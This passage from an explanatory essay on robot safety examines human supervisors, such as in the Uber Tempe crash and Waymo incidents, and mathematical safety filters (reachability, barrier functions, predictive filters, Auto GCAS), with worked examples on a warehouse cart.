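| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but predicts that she won't cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her |
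| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The supervisor looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The supervisor turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

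Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert her when it began. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely, not merely to soften the impact. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

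The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which works much like a safety filter. Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With the factory system on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are optimistic, but in a track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also stopped before hitting them or slowed sharply.

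In Volvo's simulation, the factory system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to the warning would have started braking one second before impact, after the automatic brakes had engaged.

That left the supervisor to prevent the crash. Uber required her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She was also supposed to record unusual events on a tablet. Instead, she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

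The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems reliable. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. She was still able to respond to an alert. Nineteen minutes before the crash, one sounded because the software was handing back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That is twice the reaction time in the worked example, but a response that fast would still have been useful if an alert had sounded when the radar first detected the woman.

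Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. This saved wages but removed the person most likely to object if the driver used a phone. A camera already faced the driver's seat, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second person, installed a camera system that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

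The Uber crash shows what can happen when a company weakens its automatic braking on the assumption that a person will make up for it. One crash isn't enough to estimate how often supervisors fail, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Watching several vehicles at once

A supervisor with several robots has more to do and so might be less bored. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested this with 24 people, who watched three, five, seven or nine simulated cars driving around Coventry, England. They only had to spot cars that needed help and pass them to an imaginary colleague. They did best with five to seven cars. With three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that didn't need help.

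The published abstract reports that people could cope with a temporary surge to nine cars without performing significantly worse. But Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports a considerable drop in performance at nine, and puts the average response time at 13 seconds. In both accounts, the limit for continuous watching is well below the 43 cars per person that Waymo manages by having its cars call for help.

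The experiment doesn't show how well people catch rare hazards. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each car ran into a situation that called for help about once every ten minutes. With five cars, that is one every two minutes, which keeps a person busy. Thirteen seconds is a reasonable time to assess a car that is standing still, as these were, but it is too long when a car is about to hit somebody.

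*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined what made people step in. Each car displayed a short message explaining why it had stopped. People helped 92% of the time when the message included a request for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Leaving the car alone was often the right decision, so the 94% isn't a rate of missed hazards. But it suggests that supervisors rely heavily on what the robot reports, and a supervisor who does so adds little protection when the robot wrongly indicates that it needs no help.

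People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. Normally an amber border appeared around a car's picture once the car had been stationary for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell sometimes left the border out, expecting people to miss more of the cars that needed help. Instead, people intervened more often, both correctly and unnecessarily. The border had apparently reassured them that the car had detected the delay. So an alert that reduces unnecessary interventions can also lead people to miss robots that need help.

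A different kind of alert, a vest that vibrates on the side of an approaching threat, did better in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, which leaves a little over three seconds. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where threats could also come from above and below. The vest raised their rated awareness without adding to their workload. These are self-ratings, and the study doesn't establish that participants would have prevented more collisions. Still, if supervisors fail because they don't notice threats, employers may be able to help them with better equipment as well as with more staff.

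### When the supervisor's correction is wrong

A supervisor who steps in promptly can still do the wrong thing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good human corrections are. Eight people used to controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three jobs, such as lifting an object or putting a can in its place. They could take over with a hand controller whenever the arm seemed to be failing or making no progress.

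The researchers scored the corrections by training a separate controller to do each job well and using its estimates of how quickly a given action leads to success. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of corrections. Measured from start to end, 30.1% of takeovers left the arm farther from finishing the job.

People did better when they performed the job from the start. Their actions then implied 1.91 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action, compared with 3.16 times during takeovers. This fits Bainbridge's point that taking over is harder than being in control throughout, though the gap may also arise because people tend to take over when the arm is in an awkward position.

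People can score badly on this measure for choosing a different but sound approach, such as grasping an object from the other side. The jobs also involved no danger. Steering an arm through a delicate task takes more skill than pressing a stop button, so the figures probably understate how well people can make a robot safe when stopping is enough. They are more relevant where the supervisor has to steer the robot out of danger.

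Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and that the quality of its action at that moment hardly mattered. Similarly, the supervisors in Deng and colleagues' experiments mostly rescued arms that were stuck. If supervisors monitor for safety in the same way, they may miss a single dangerous move by a robot that had been behaving well.

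A supervisor with plenty of time can still answer wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A supervisor in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, though nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

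All seven companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this, and asks whether a slow connection or a supervisor without an American driving licence was to blame. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still, and the supervisor was in the United States rather than the Philippines. Whatever the reason for the answer, the supervisor overruled a car that had been right to stop. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so ignoring it was hardly a mistake peculiar to remote staff.)

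Nobody outside the companies knows even roughly how often an answer contains such a mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Measuring supervisors' reliability would also require a count of the hazards they missed and the answers they got wrong.

### Unfamiliar hazards and time to think

Without these figures, it is also unclear how often supervisors succeed, because a prevented crash usually leaves no accident report. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, according to the NTSB, the supervisor steered away from an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and hit a parked car. The incident was recorded only because the car hit something.

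The case for human supervisors is that they can recognise hazards that a filter's designers left out of its failure set. Before the fatal Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but its supervisors had met such pedestrians on the road and been trained for them. People can also use context to tell that a worker with a ladder on her shoulder is about to swing round, or that a police officer's wave takes precedence over a red light. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers are wrong to treat variable human behaviour as a liability to control, because few of their own safety measures would work if people didn't adapt.

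Few studies have measured this advantage. Wang and colleagues cite search-and-rescue research in which teams of people and robots outperformed fully autonomous systems, with human awareness mattering most when conditions went beyond what the robots could handle. Most experiments on supervision can't detect the advantage, because the experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as a hazard in order to score a response, which excludes the surprises that people are supposed to handle well. The evidence for human weaknesses is much better than the evidence for human strengths, partly because the weaknesses are easier to test.

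The time a hazard allows is a better guide to whether a person can help. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a person can handle a failure if the process can run on safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

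According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still struck a student, who had minor injuries. A supervisor in Michigan then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. No remote supervisor could have braked in time, but the car's software could hardly have dealt with everything that followed.

One person can handle several problems at once when the robots have already stopped. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested remote control of automated vehicles at road works and found that people could manage several requests in parallel and were more satisfied with two at a time than with one. The limit on parallel requests depended largely on how long a vehicle could wait and how many missed requests the fleet operator would accept.

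Human mistakes are also easier to correct when the robot is stationary. In Austin the supervisor could have taken another look at the bus, or Waymo could have required a second person to confirm the answer, and the stop would only have been slightly longer. When a worker steps out in front of a moving cart, there is no time for a second check, so software on the cart has to apply the brakes.

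## How a safety filter works when the robot's motion is well understood

To brake in time, software on the cart needs three numbers: the gap to the worker, the cart's speed, and the strongest braking the cart can manage. Call them d, v and a. Braking takes up v²/(2a), as in the stopping-distance formula for remote supervisors, so the cart can still stop short of the worker if

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with brakes that slow the cart by 2 m/s every second, the stopping distance is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 metre. At 4 m/s it is 4 metres. For now, we assume that the worker freezes when she sees the cart and that the racks leave no room to swerve. The failure set is every state in which the gap has closed, and the unsafe set also includes every state in which the gap is shorter than the stopping distance.

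The argument's third premise is that a filter's guarantee depends on a dynamics model, and for the cart this model is a one-line equation from school physics. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes three methods for turning a model into a filter: reachability, control barrier functions and predictive filters. For the cart, all three can identify the same states as safe, but they differ in how the cart behaves as it nears the worker and in how much computing they need for more complicated robots.

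### Reachability

Reachability analysis computes the unsafe set directly. It gives every state s a safety value:

V(s) = min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

The margin is the current distance from failure, which for the cart is the gap d. The second term is the best value the cart can achieve from the next state onwards. V is therefore the smallest gap that will occur if the cart does its best from now on. If V is negative, the cart can no longer avoid the worker.

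Suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s towards a worker 0.8 metres away, and time is divided into half-second steps. The best action is full braking. After the first step, the cart has slowed to 1 m/s and covered 0.75 metres, leaving a gap of 0.05 metres. After the second, it has stopped 0.2 metres beyond where the worker was standing. Working backwards, the final state has a value of −0.2, the state before it has a value of min{0.05, −0.2} = −0.2, and the starting state has a value of min{0.8, −0.2} = −0.2. The starting state is therefore in the unsafe set, even though the cart is still 0.8 metres from the worker. With a starting gap of 1.5 metres, the same calculation gives a value of V = 0.5.

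For the cart, V is d − v²/(2a), but most robots have no such formula. For them, a computer lays a grid over the possible states, starts with the margin at every grid point, and applies the rule repeatedly until the values settle. Wabersich and colleagues did this for a pendulum balanced on its end, whose state consists of its angle and speed. A grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of points, a robot with six state variables and 100 grid values for each would take the same laptop more than 90 years.

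Engineers can do the calculation before the robot goes into service, but only for surroundings they know in advance. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that the calculation takes too much computation to repeat each time a moving robot's sensors detect a new arrangement of obstacles, and trains neural networks to approximate the result.

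Once V is available, the filter passes the task policy's action unchanged as long as V is above a small threshold ε. When V falls to ε, the filter instead applies the action that gives the highest next value of V, which for the cart is full braking. The threshold allows for rounding errors in the grid and for any drop in V between two checks. With a threshold of zero and continuous checking, no other filter can interfere less and still keep the cart safe.

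The drawback is that the cart moves jerkily. It rolls at full speed until it is one metre from the worker, then brakes as hard as it can. If the filter releases the brakes, the task policy commands the cart forward again, and the filter brakes again. The command can switch between rolling and braking many times a second, which engineers call chattering.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let h = d − v²/(2a), the distance the cart would have left over after an emergency stop. The rule is

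rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ sets how much of the remaining margin the cart may use up per second. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. At zero it may not shrink at all. In the worst case h decays exponentially, getting ever closer to zero without crossing it.

To turn this rule into a limit on the motors, let u be the cart's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks by v metres per second, and the stopping distance v²/(2a) changes at a rate of vu/a. The rule becomes

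−v − vu/a ≥ −γh

and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With a gap of 2 metres and a speed of 2 m/s, h is 2 − 1 = 1. If γ is 1, the limit is 2 × (1 × 1/2 − 1) = −1, so the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, which is half its maximum deceleration. The reachability filter would not yet intervene at this point. The table gives the highest acceleration each filter permits at 2 m/s, in m/s².

| Gap | Margin h | Reachability switch (ε = 0) | Barrier, γ = 1 | Barrier, γ = 4 |
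|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | no limit | +1 | +10 |
| 3 m | 2 m | no limit | 0 | +6 |
| 2 m | 1 m | no limit | −1 | +2 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | no limit | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 m | 0.25 m | no limit | −1.75 | −1 |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With γ at 1, a cart travelling at 2 m/s has to start slowing three metres from the worker. With γ at 4, it can hold its speed until it is 1.5 metres away, but then it brakes more sharply. A lower γ therefore gives a smoother ride but makes the filter more conservative.

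If the task policy's action breaks the limit, the filter applies the closest action within it. For a robot with several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted combination of motor commands nearest to the proposed one. Computers solve such problems very quickly, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

(Left to itself, this cart would creep towards the worker for ever without quite touching her. Designers who want it to stop half a metre away subtract 0.5 from h.)

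The difficulty is finding h. The cart's stopping rule gives one immediately, but Wabersich and colleagues say that how to find h in general for complicated robots whose motors have limits is an open research question.

### Predictive filters

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action and then brings the robot to a state where it can safely remain. For example, the cart could carry out the task policy's action for the next tenth of a second and then brake to a standstill. If this plan avoids the worker, the filter allows the action. This method does not need a grid or a barrier function for the whole range of states.

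Suppose the task policy proposes to keep rolling at 2 m/s. From a gap of 1.25 metres, the cart will be 1.05 metres away after a tenth of a second and need one metre to stop, so the filter accepts the action. From a gap of 1.15 metres, the cart will be 0.95 metres away and unable to stop in time, so the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still lets it stop. Braking at 0.5 m/s² is enough, because it slows the cart to 1.95 m/s at a distance of 0.953 metres, and the cart then needs 0.951 metres to stop. One step later, the cart will have to brake almost as hard as it can.

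The cart rarely carries out the whole plan. It takes the first action and then searches for a new plan, keeping the old one as a backup. If the search fails, the rest of the old plan is still valid, so the cart always has a safe action to take.

The plan must look far enough ahead for the robot to reach safety. The cart takes one second to stop from 2 m/s. A filter that plans only half a second ahead can find a way to stop only when the cart is moving at 1 m/s or less, so it effectively limits the cart to that speed. Longer plans remove this limit but require more computation, which the robot has to do while it moves.

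Wabersich and colleagues tested the three methods on a pendulum that was allowed to lean about 17 degrees either way. Its motor was weak and could hold it still only up to about 9 degrees, so a pendulum at rest at 10 degrees was within the permitted range but already in the unsafe set. To push the pendulum past its limits, the task policy commanded the motor's full force, first one way and then the other, for six seconds. Every filter kept the pendulum within the limits. The barrier filter acted smoothly but forbade more states than the reachability filter did. The predictive filter changed the commands less than any other filter when it planned 20 steps ahead, but more than any other when it planned only two. Its longer plans also took orders of magnitude more computing than the other filters.

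The researchers also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it had every future command in advance. It overrode the task policy for about the first two seconds and then did not intervene again. It outperformed all three methods by much more than they differed from one another. A filter on a real robot doesn't have the task policy's future commands, so it can't avoid some needless interference, even with a perfect model of the motion.

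### What the guarantee covers

If the robot starts outside the unsafe set and the filter allows only actions that keep it outside, the robot never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is by induction, since the robot starts safe and every permitted action leaves it safe a moment later. The proof relies on five assumptions.

1. The model is correct. The cart really does lose 2 m/s every second when it brakes, on this floor and with this load; if the brakes are weaker, the proof describes a different cart. The worker also moves only in ways that the model allows.
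2. The filter knows the state. If the cart's laser scanner overstates the gap by 10 centimetres, the cart may brake 10 centimetres too late. Engineers who know the largest possible error can subtract it from d.
3. The robot has enough braking power, or enough motor power, to carry out the action the filter chooses.
4. The computation finishes in time. Every tenth of a second of delay costs 20 centimetres at 2 m/s. Hsu and colleagues add that a proof about separate time steps must also cover the moments between them.
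5. The failure set is complete. If a spilled load counts as harm, and the boxes slide off when the cart brakes harder than 1 m/s², the usable braking limit is 1 m/s² and the stopping distance doubles to two metres.

The filter misses no hazards while all five assumptions hold, but if any of them fails, the proof does not show how often the robot will cause harm.

### When no action is good enough

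Sometimes no available action satisfies the filter's constraint. The cart's barrier function avoids this as long as h is zero or more, because the required braking then never exceeds a. This works only because h includes the braking limit. If the designers had instead used the gap itself as the margin, with γ at 1, the rule would be that the speed in metres per second may not exceed the gap in metres. A cart moving at 6 m/s with a gap of 6 metres obeys this rule, but to keep obeying it, the cart would have to brake at 6 m/s², three times harder than it can. Its stopping distance is 9 metres, so it was in the unsafe set before the filter detected a problem.

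The constraint can also become impossible to satisfy because the robot's surroundings have changed. If the worker steps out 80 centimetres ahead of a cart travelling at 2 m/s, h immediately drops from well above zero to −0.2. Two constraints can also conflict, as when the cart may need to brake at 2 m/s² to miss the worker but at no more than 1 m/s² to avoid a forklift close behind it.

The optimisation then has no solution, and the engineers must have decided beforehand what the robot should do. It can apply the fallback action at full strength, or it can choose the action that breaks the constraint by the smallest amount. Neither option preserves the guarantee, but the choice can still affect how severe a collision is. With full braking from 80 centimetres, the cart hits the worker at 0.9 m/s instead of 2 m/s, with a fifth of the energy. Uber's software held back hard braking in this situation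 in Tempe.

### Robot arms that slow down for people

So far the worker has stood still. If she walks towards the cart instead, the gap closes from both sides. Industrial robot arms that work near people face the same problem, and the usual answer is a minimum separation distance that allows for her movement:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates this for a small arm moving at up to 0.3 m/s near a person whose hand moves at up to 0.8 m/s. The arm takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop. The last column gives the result of the same formula for the cart, assuming a worker walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and plausible values for the last three terms.

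| Term | Meaning | Arm | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.18 m | 1.65 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.02 m | 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.02 m | 1.00 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.08 m | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.03 m |
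| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Total | about 0.35 m | 3.00 m |

The S_s line is the cart's original stopping rule, which required one metre. Allowing for a moving worker, reaction time and imperfect sensors triples that distance. In both columns, the worker's movement accounts for more than half of the total.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of that specification. It covers the separation distance in a normative annex, so a workplace that claims to meet the standard must comply with the annex. The cart column is only an illustration. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists mobile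 platforms among the applications that the companion standard for the robots themselves leaves out.

A robot can use the formula in reverse, to find the highest safe speed for the present distance S. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives such a limit for robot arms. If C stands for all the sensing errors together, a is the braking limit and T is the reaction time, the algebra gives

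v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed. With the cart's numbers, it may travel at 2 m/s when the worker is three metres away, 1.4 m/s at two metres and 0.7 m/s at one metre, and it must stand still by 0.3 metres.

Working installations are often simpler. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, stops if the person enters the protective field, and returns to full speed once both are clear. Because the arm can restart automatically, such a filter can replace a person watching the robot without requiring someone to reset it after each stop.

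Safety stops still reduce working time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame many needless stops on the assumption that a person keeps moving at a constant speed. Their barrier function also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get during an emergency stop. In tests on a real arm, the version that mainly adjusted the arm's speed strayed 63% less from the planned path than the version that swerved. This comparison doesn't show how much working time either version would save over a standard industrial filter.

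### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn and fly a working aircraft into the ground. Crashes of this kind cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The first remedy was to warn the pilot, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six different warning systems did not change the F-16's accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and conscious pilots received so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

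The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It works like a predictive filter with a single fixed plan, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how software simulates this recovery from the aircraft's present state, using its mass, configuration and available thrust, and including the delay before the manoeuvre begins. The software then compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map, reduced to a profile that keeps only the highest point at each distance so that the simplification errs towards caution. When the predicted path touches that profile, the autopilot takes over, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot can override it.

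Skoog lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The order makes sense because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would probably have switched off a filter that kept taking the controls from them, as they did with the warning systems. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns the second priority into a test, under which a recovery isn't a nuisance if it has to push at least one control to its limit before the aircraft's closest approach. On the cart, that would mean braking fully at one metre rather than slowing gently at three.

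The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on an experimental F-16 over 22 years of development, and in 1995 it saved that aircraft from a real crash. Air Combat Command counts another 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in a test programme that ended in 2010. The US Air Force put the system into service in 2014. By December 2026 it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two types of carrier aircraft.

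The number of saves depends on who judges them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, though its count may be older. For a different version of the system on the F-22, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with three saves, while Lockheed Martin credited it with only one. An investigator who calls something a save has to decide that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. Deaths are easier to count, and the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* puts the F-16's death rate from this type of crash at zero since installation. AFRL's estimate is slightly more modest, at 98% of such deaths prevented.

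*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a barrier-style filter on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The filter computes a safety value h by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. The share is close to zero far from any limit and reaches one at the limit. On the cart, with β at 2 and half a metre of margin, the backup's share would be 37%. If the task policy commanded a constant speed, the cart would brake at 37% of full power. The pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the aircraft passed all 14 test points.

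The aircraft briefly exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limits, but the aircraft responded with a slight lag and overshot. Such an overshoot cannot happen in the researchers' model, which treats the aircraft as a single point with no wind. The overshoot was harmless here, and a designer can allow for it by setting the limit a little lower. But the proof applied to the model, and even this very well-understood aircraft departed from it slightly.

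### Why these two cases work

A safety filter has a relatively easy problem to solve on both a robot arm and a falling jet. The arm is bolted to the floor, sensors in its joints measure its position, and the manufacturer publishes its stopping time. The jet's designers know its mass and thrust and have decades of flight data. The ground doesn't move, and the jet has a map of it on board before take-off. Both machines also have a fallback action that is nearly always right, since the arm can stop and the jet can pull up.

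The person near the arm is much harder to predict. The separation formula assumes only that she moves no faster than a stated speed, and it reserves enough room for her to walk straight at the robot. The third premise therefore needs a qualification. An inaccurate model can support a guarantee, but only if its errors are all on the safe side, and the cruder the model, the more room the robot has to leave.

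Auto GCAS is harder to extend when the obstacle is another aircraft. The same engineers built a version that also avoids mid-air collisions, and it worked in flight tests in 2017. Ahead of further tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that the Air Force still couldn't put it into service. Each aircraft needs data on the others' positions and motion, and there was no suitable encrypted data link fast enough to send it.

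## Why accurate models are hard to get for complex robots

Dust on a warehouse floor can invalidate the cart's safety guarantee. The stopping rule assumes that the brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s every second. If dust under the wheels cuts that to 1.2 m/s, a cart travelling at 2 m/s needs 2² ÷ (2 × 1.2) = 1.67 metres to stop. The filter still uses the old figure, so it reports no danger and lets the cart roll until the worker is one metre away. It brakes fully at that point, but the cart still hits her at about 1.3 m/s.

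Engineers can restore the guarantee by assuming the worst floor conditions. If they can show that braking never drops below 1.2 m/s², they can use that value in the formula and the cart will always stop in time. But the cart must then keep gaps two thirds longer, even when the floor is clean. In an aisle with only one metre to spare, its top speed falls from 2 m/s to 1.55 m/s.

The figure of 1.2 gives an error bound, a proven limit on how far the model's predictions can be from what happens. The extra distance makes the filter conservative, because on a clean floor it now forbids states from which the cart could have stopped. If braking can fall short of its stated value by a fraction e, every stopping distance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e).

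| Largest possible shortfall in braking | Distance to keep at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m |
| 10% | 1.11 m |
| 20% | 1.25 m |
| 40% | 1.67 m |
| 60% | 2.50 m |
| 80% | 5.00 m |

A possible error of 10% adds 11 centimetres to the distance the cart must allow for stopping. A possible error of 80% adds four metres, which few aisles have room for. Every model contains some error, so the argument's fourth premise, that complex robots often lack an accurate model, depends on whether engineers can prove a limit on the error small enough for the robot to stay useful. Proving the limit is often harder than making the error small. A thousand test stops at 1.2 m/s² or better don't prove that the brakes will always do as well, because a later stop may be on spilled oil.

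Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *SHIELD* that no accurate model is available for complex humanoids in everyday surroundings. How serious this is depends on what is missing.

### Missing equations, unknown quantities and oversized calculations

Nobody has usable equations for some of the things a robot deals with. A towel obeys ordinary physics, but describing every fold takes more numbers than a camera can supply, and people don't follow equations at all. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a set of robot tasks that exist both in simulation and in reality, simulates wiping ink off a whiteboard by dividing the ink into small cells. It adds up the eraser's passes over each cell, weighted by how hard the eraser presses, and deletes the cell once the total reaches a threshold. This rule is a sensible way to score a robot's wiping, but it doesn't come from the physics of ink, so it gives no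 limit on the error for a mark that has been drying for a week.

More often the equations exist, but some of the numbers in them are unknown or keep changing. The cart's stopping rule still holds on a dusty floor, but the value of *a* is wrong. Friction, load, wear and signal delay cause the same problem. The whiteboard benchmark also includes a block of jelly. The researchers could measure its size and mass but had to estimate its stiffness.

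Engineers can often find such numbers by adjusting a simulator until it reproduces recordings of the real machine. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) fits nine quantities this way for a wheeled humanoid. Including joint friction and delay removed much of the difference between simulated and real movements, but not all of it. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), fitting the contact settings of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, to real data cut the average error in its predicted paths from 1.14 to 0.73. Almost two thirds of the error remained, which suggests that much of it came from MuJoCo's equations rather than from the numbers used in them.

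Some robots have good equations and parameter values, but an unsafe set that is too large to compute. Reachability analysis needs a value for every cell of a grid. With 100 values per state variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs 100³ cells, or a million. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), six variables need more than 10¹² cells, and storing one number for each takes several terabytes. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables. A robot arm has at least two per joint, for its angle and its speed, so an arm with seven joints has at least 14, far beyond the limit. A humanoid with 29 joints has 58, plus 12 for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Those 70 variables require 100⁷⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰ cells.

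A faster computer will not solve that, but the grid count is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks. It rules out one way of using a model, and the model itself may be accurate. Barrier functions and predictive filters need no grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a neural network to approximate the safety value, and report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables, more than the humanoid has. However, showing that such a network is also accurate where researchers have not tested it requires a separate proof.

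Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the choice of filtering method depends mostly on whether the robot's equations are available in written form and on how many state variables it has. A robot can be difficult in one respect but not the other. For example, a soft rubber finger may lack usable equations, while a large industrial arm has excellent equations but too many variables for a grid-based method.

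### Why contact is the hard case

A robot arm moving through empty air is fairly easy to model, but contact is harder because forces switch on and off. Lowering a gripper two millimetres from just above a table may take the force on it from the table from zero to a large value. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of jobs such as inserting, grinding and cutting, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain that the governing equations change abruptly as a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. A single barrier function often stops being valid when the equations change.

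Contact also turns small errors in position into large forces. Suppose an arm is polishing a steel panel, and the two flex by a total of one millimetre under a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. If the model places the panel one millimetre too low, the arm pushes 100 newtons harder than intended. Against a sponge a hundred times softer, the same error adds one newton. An error bound of one millimetre is excellent for keeping an arm away from people, but it may be useless for washing a patient's back, where the arm could meet a bony shoulder.

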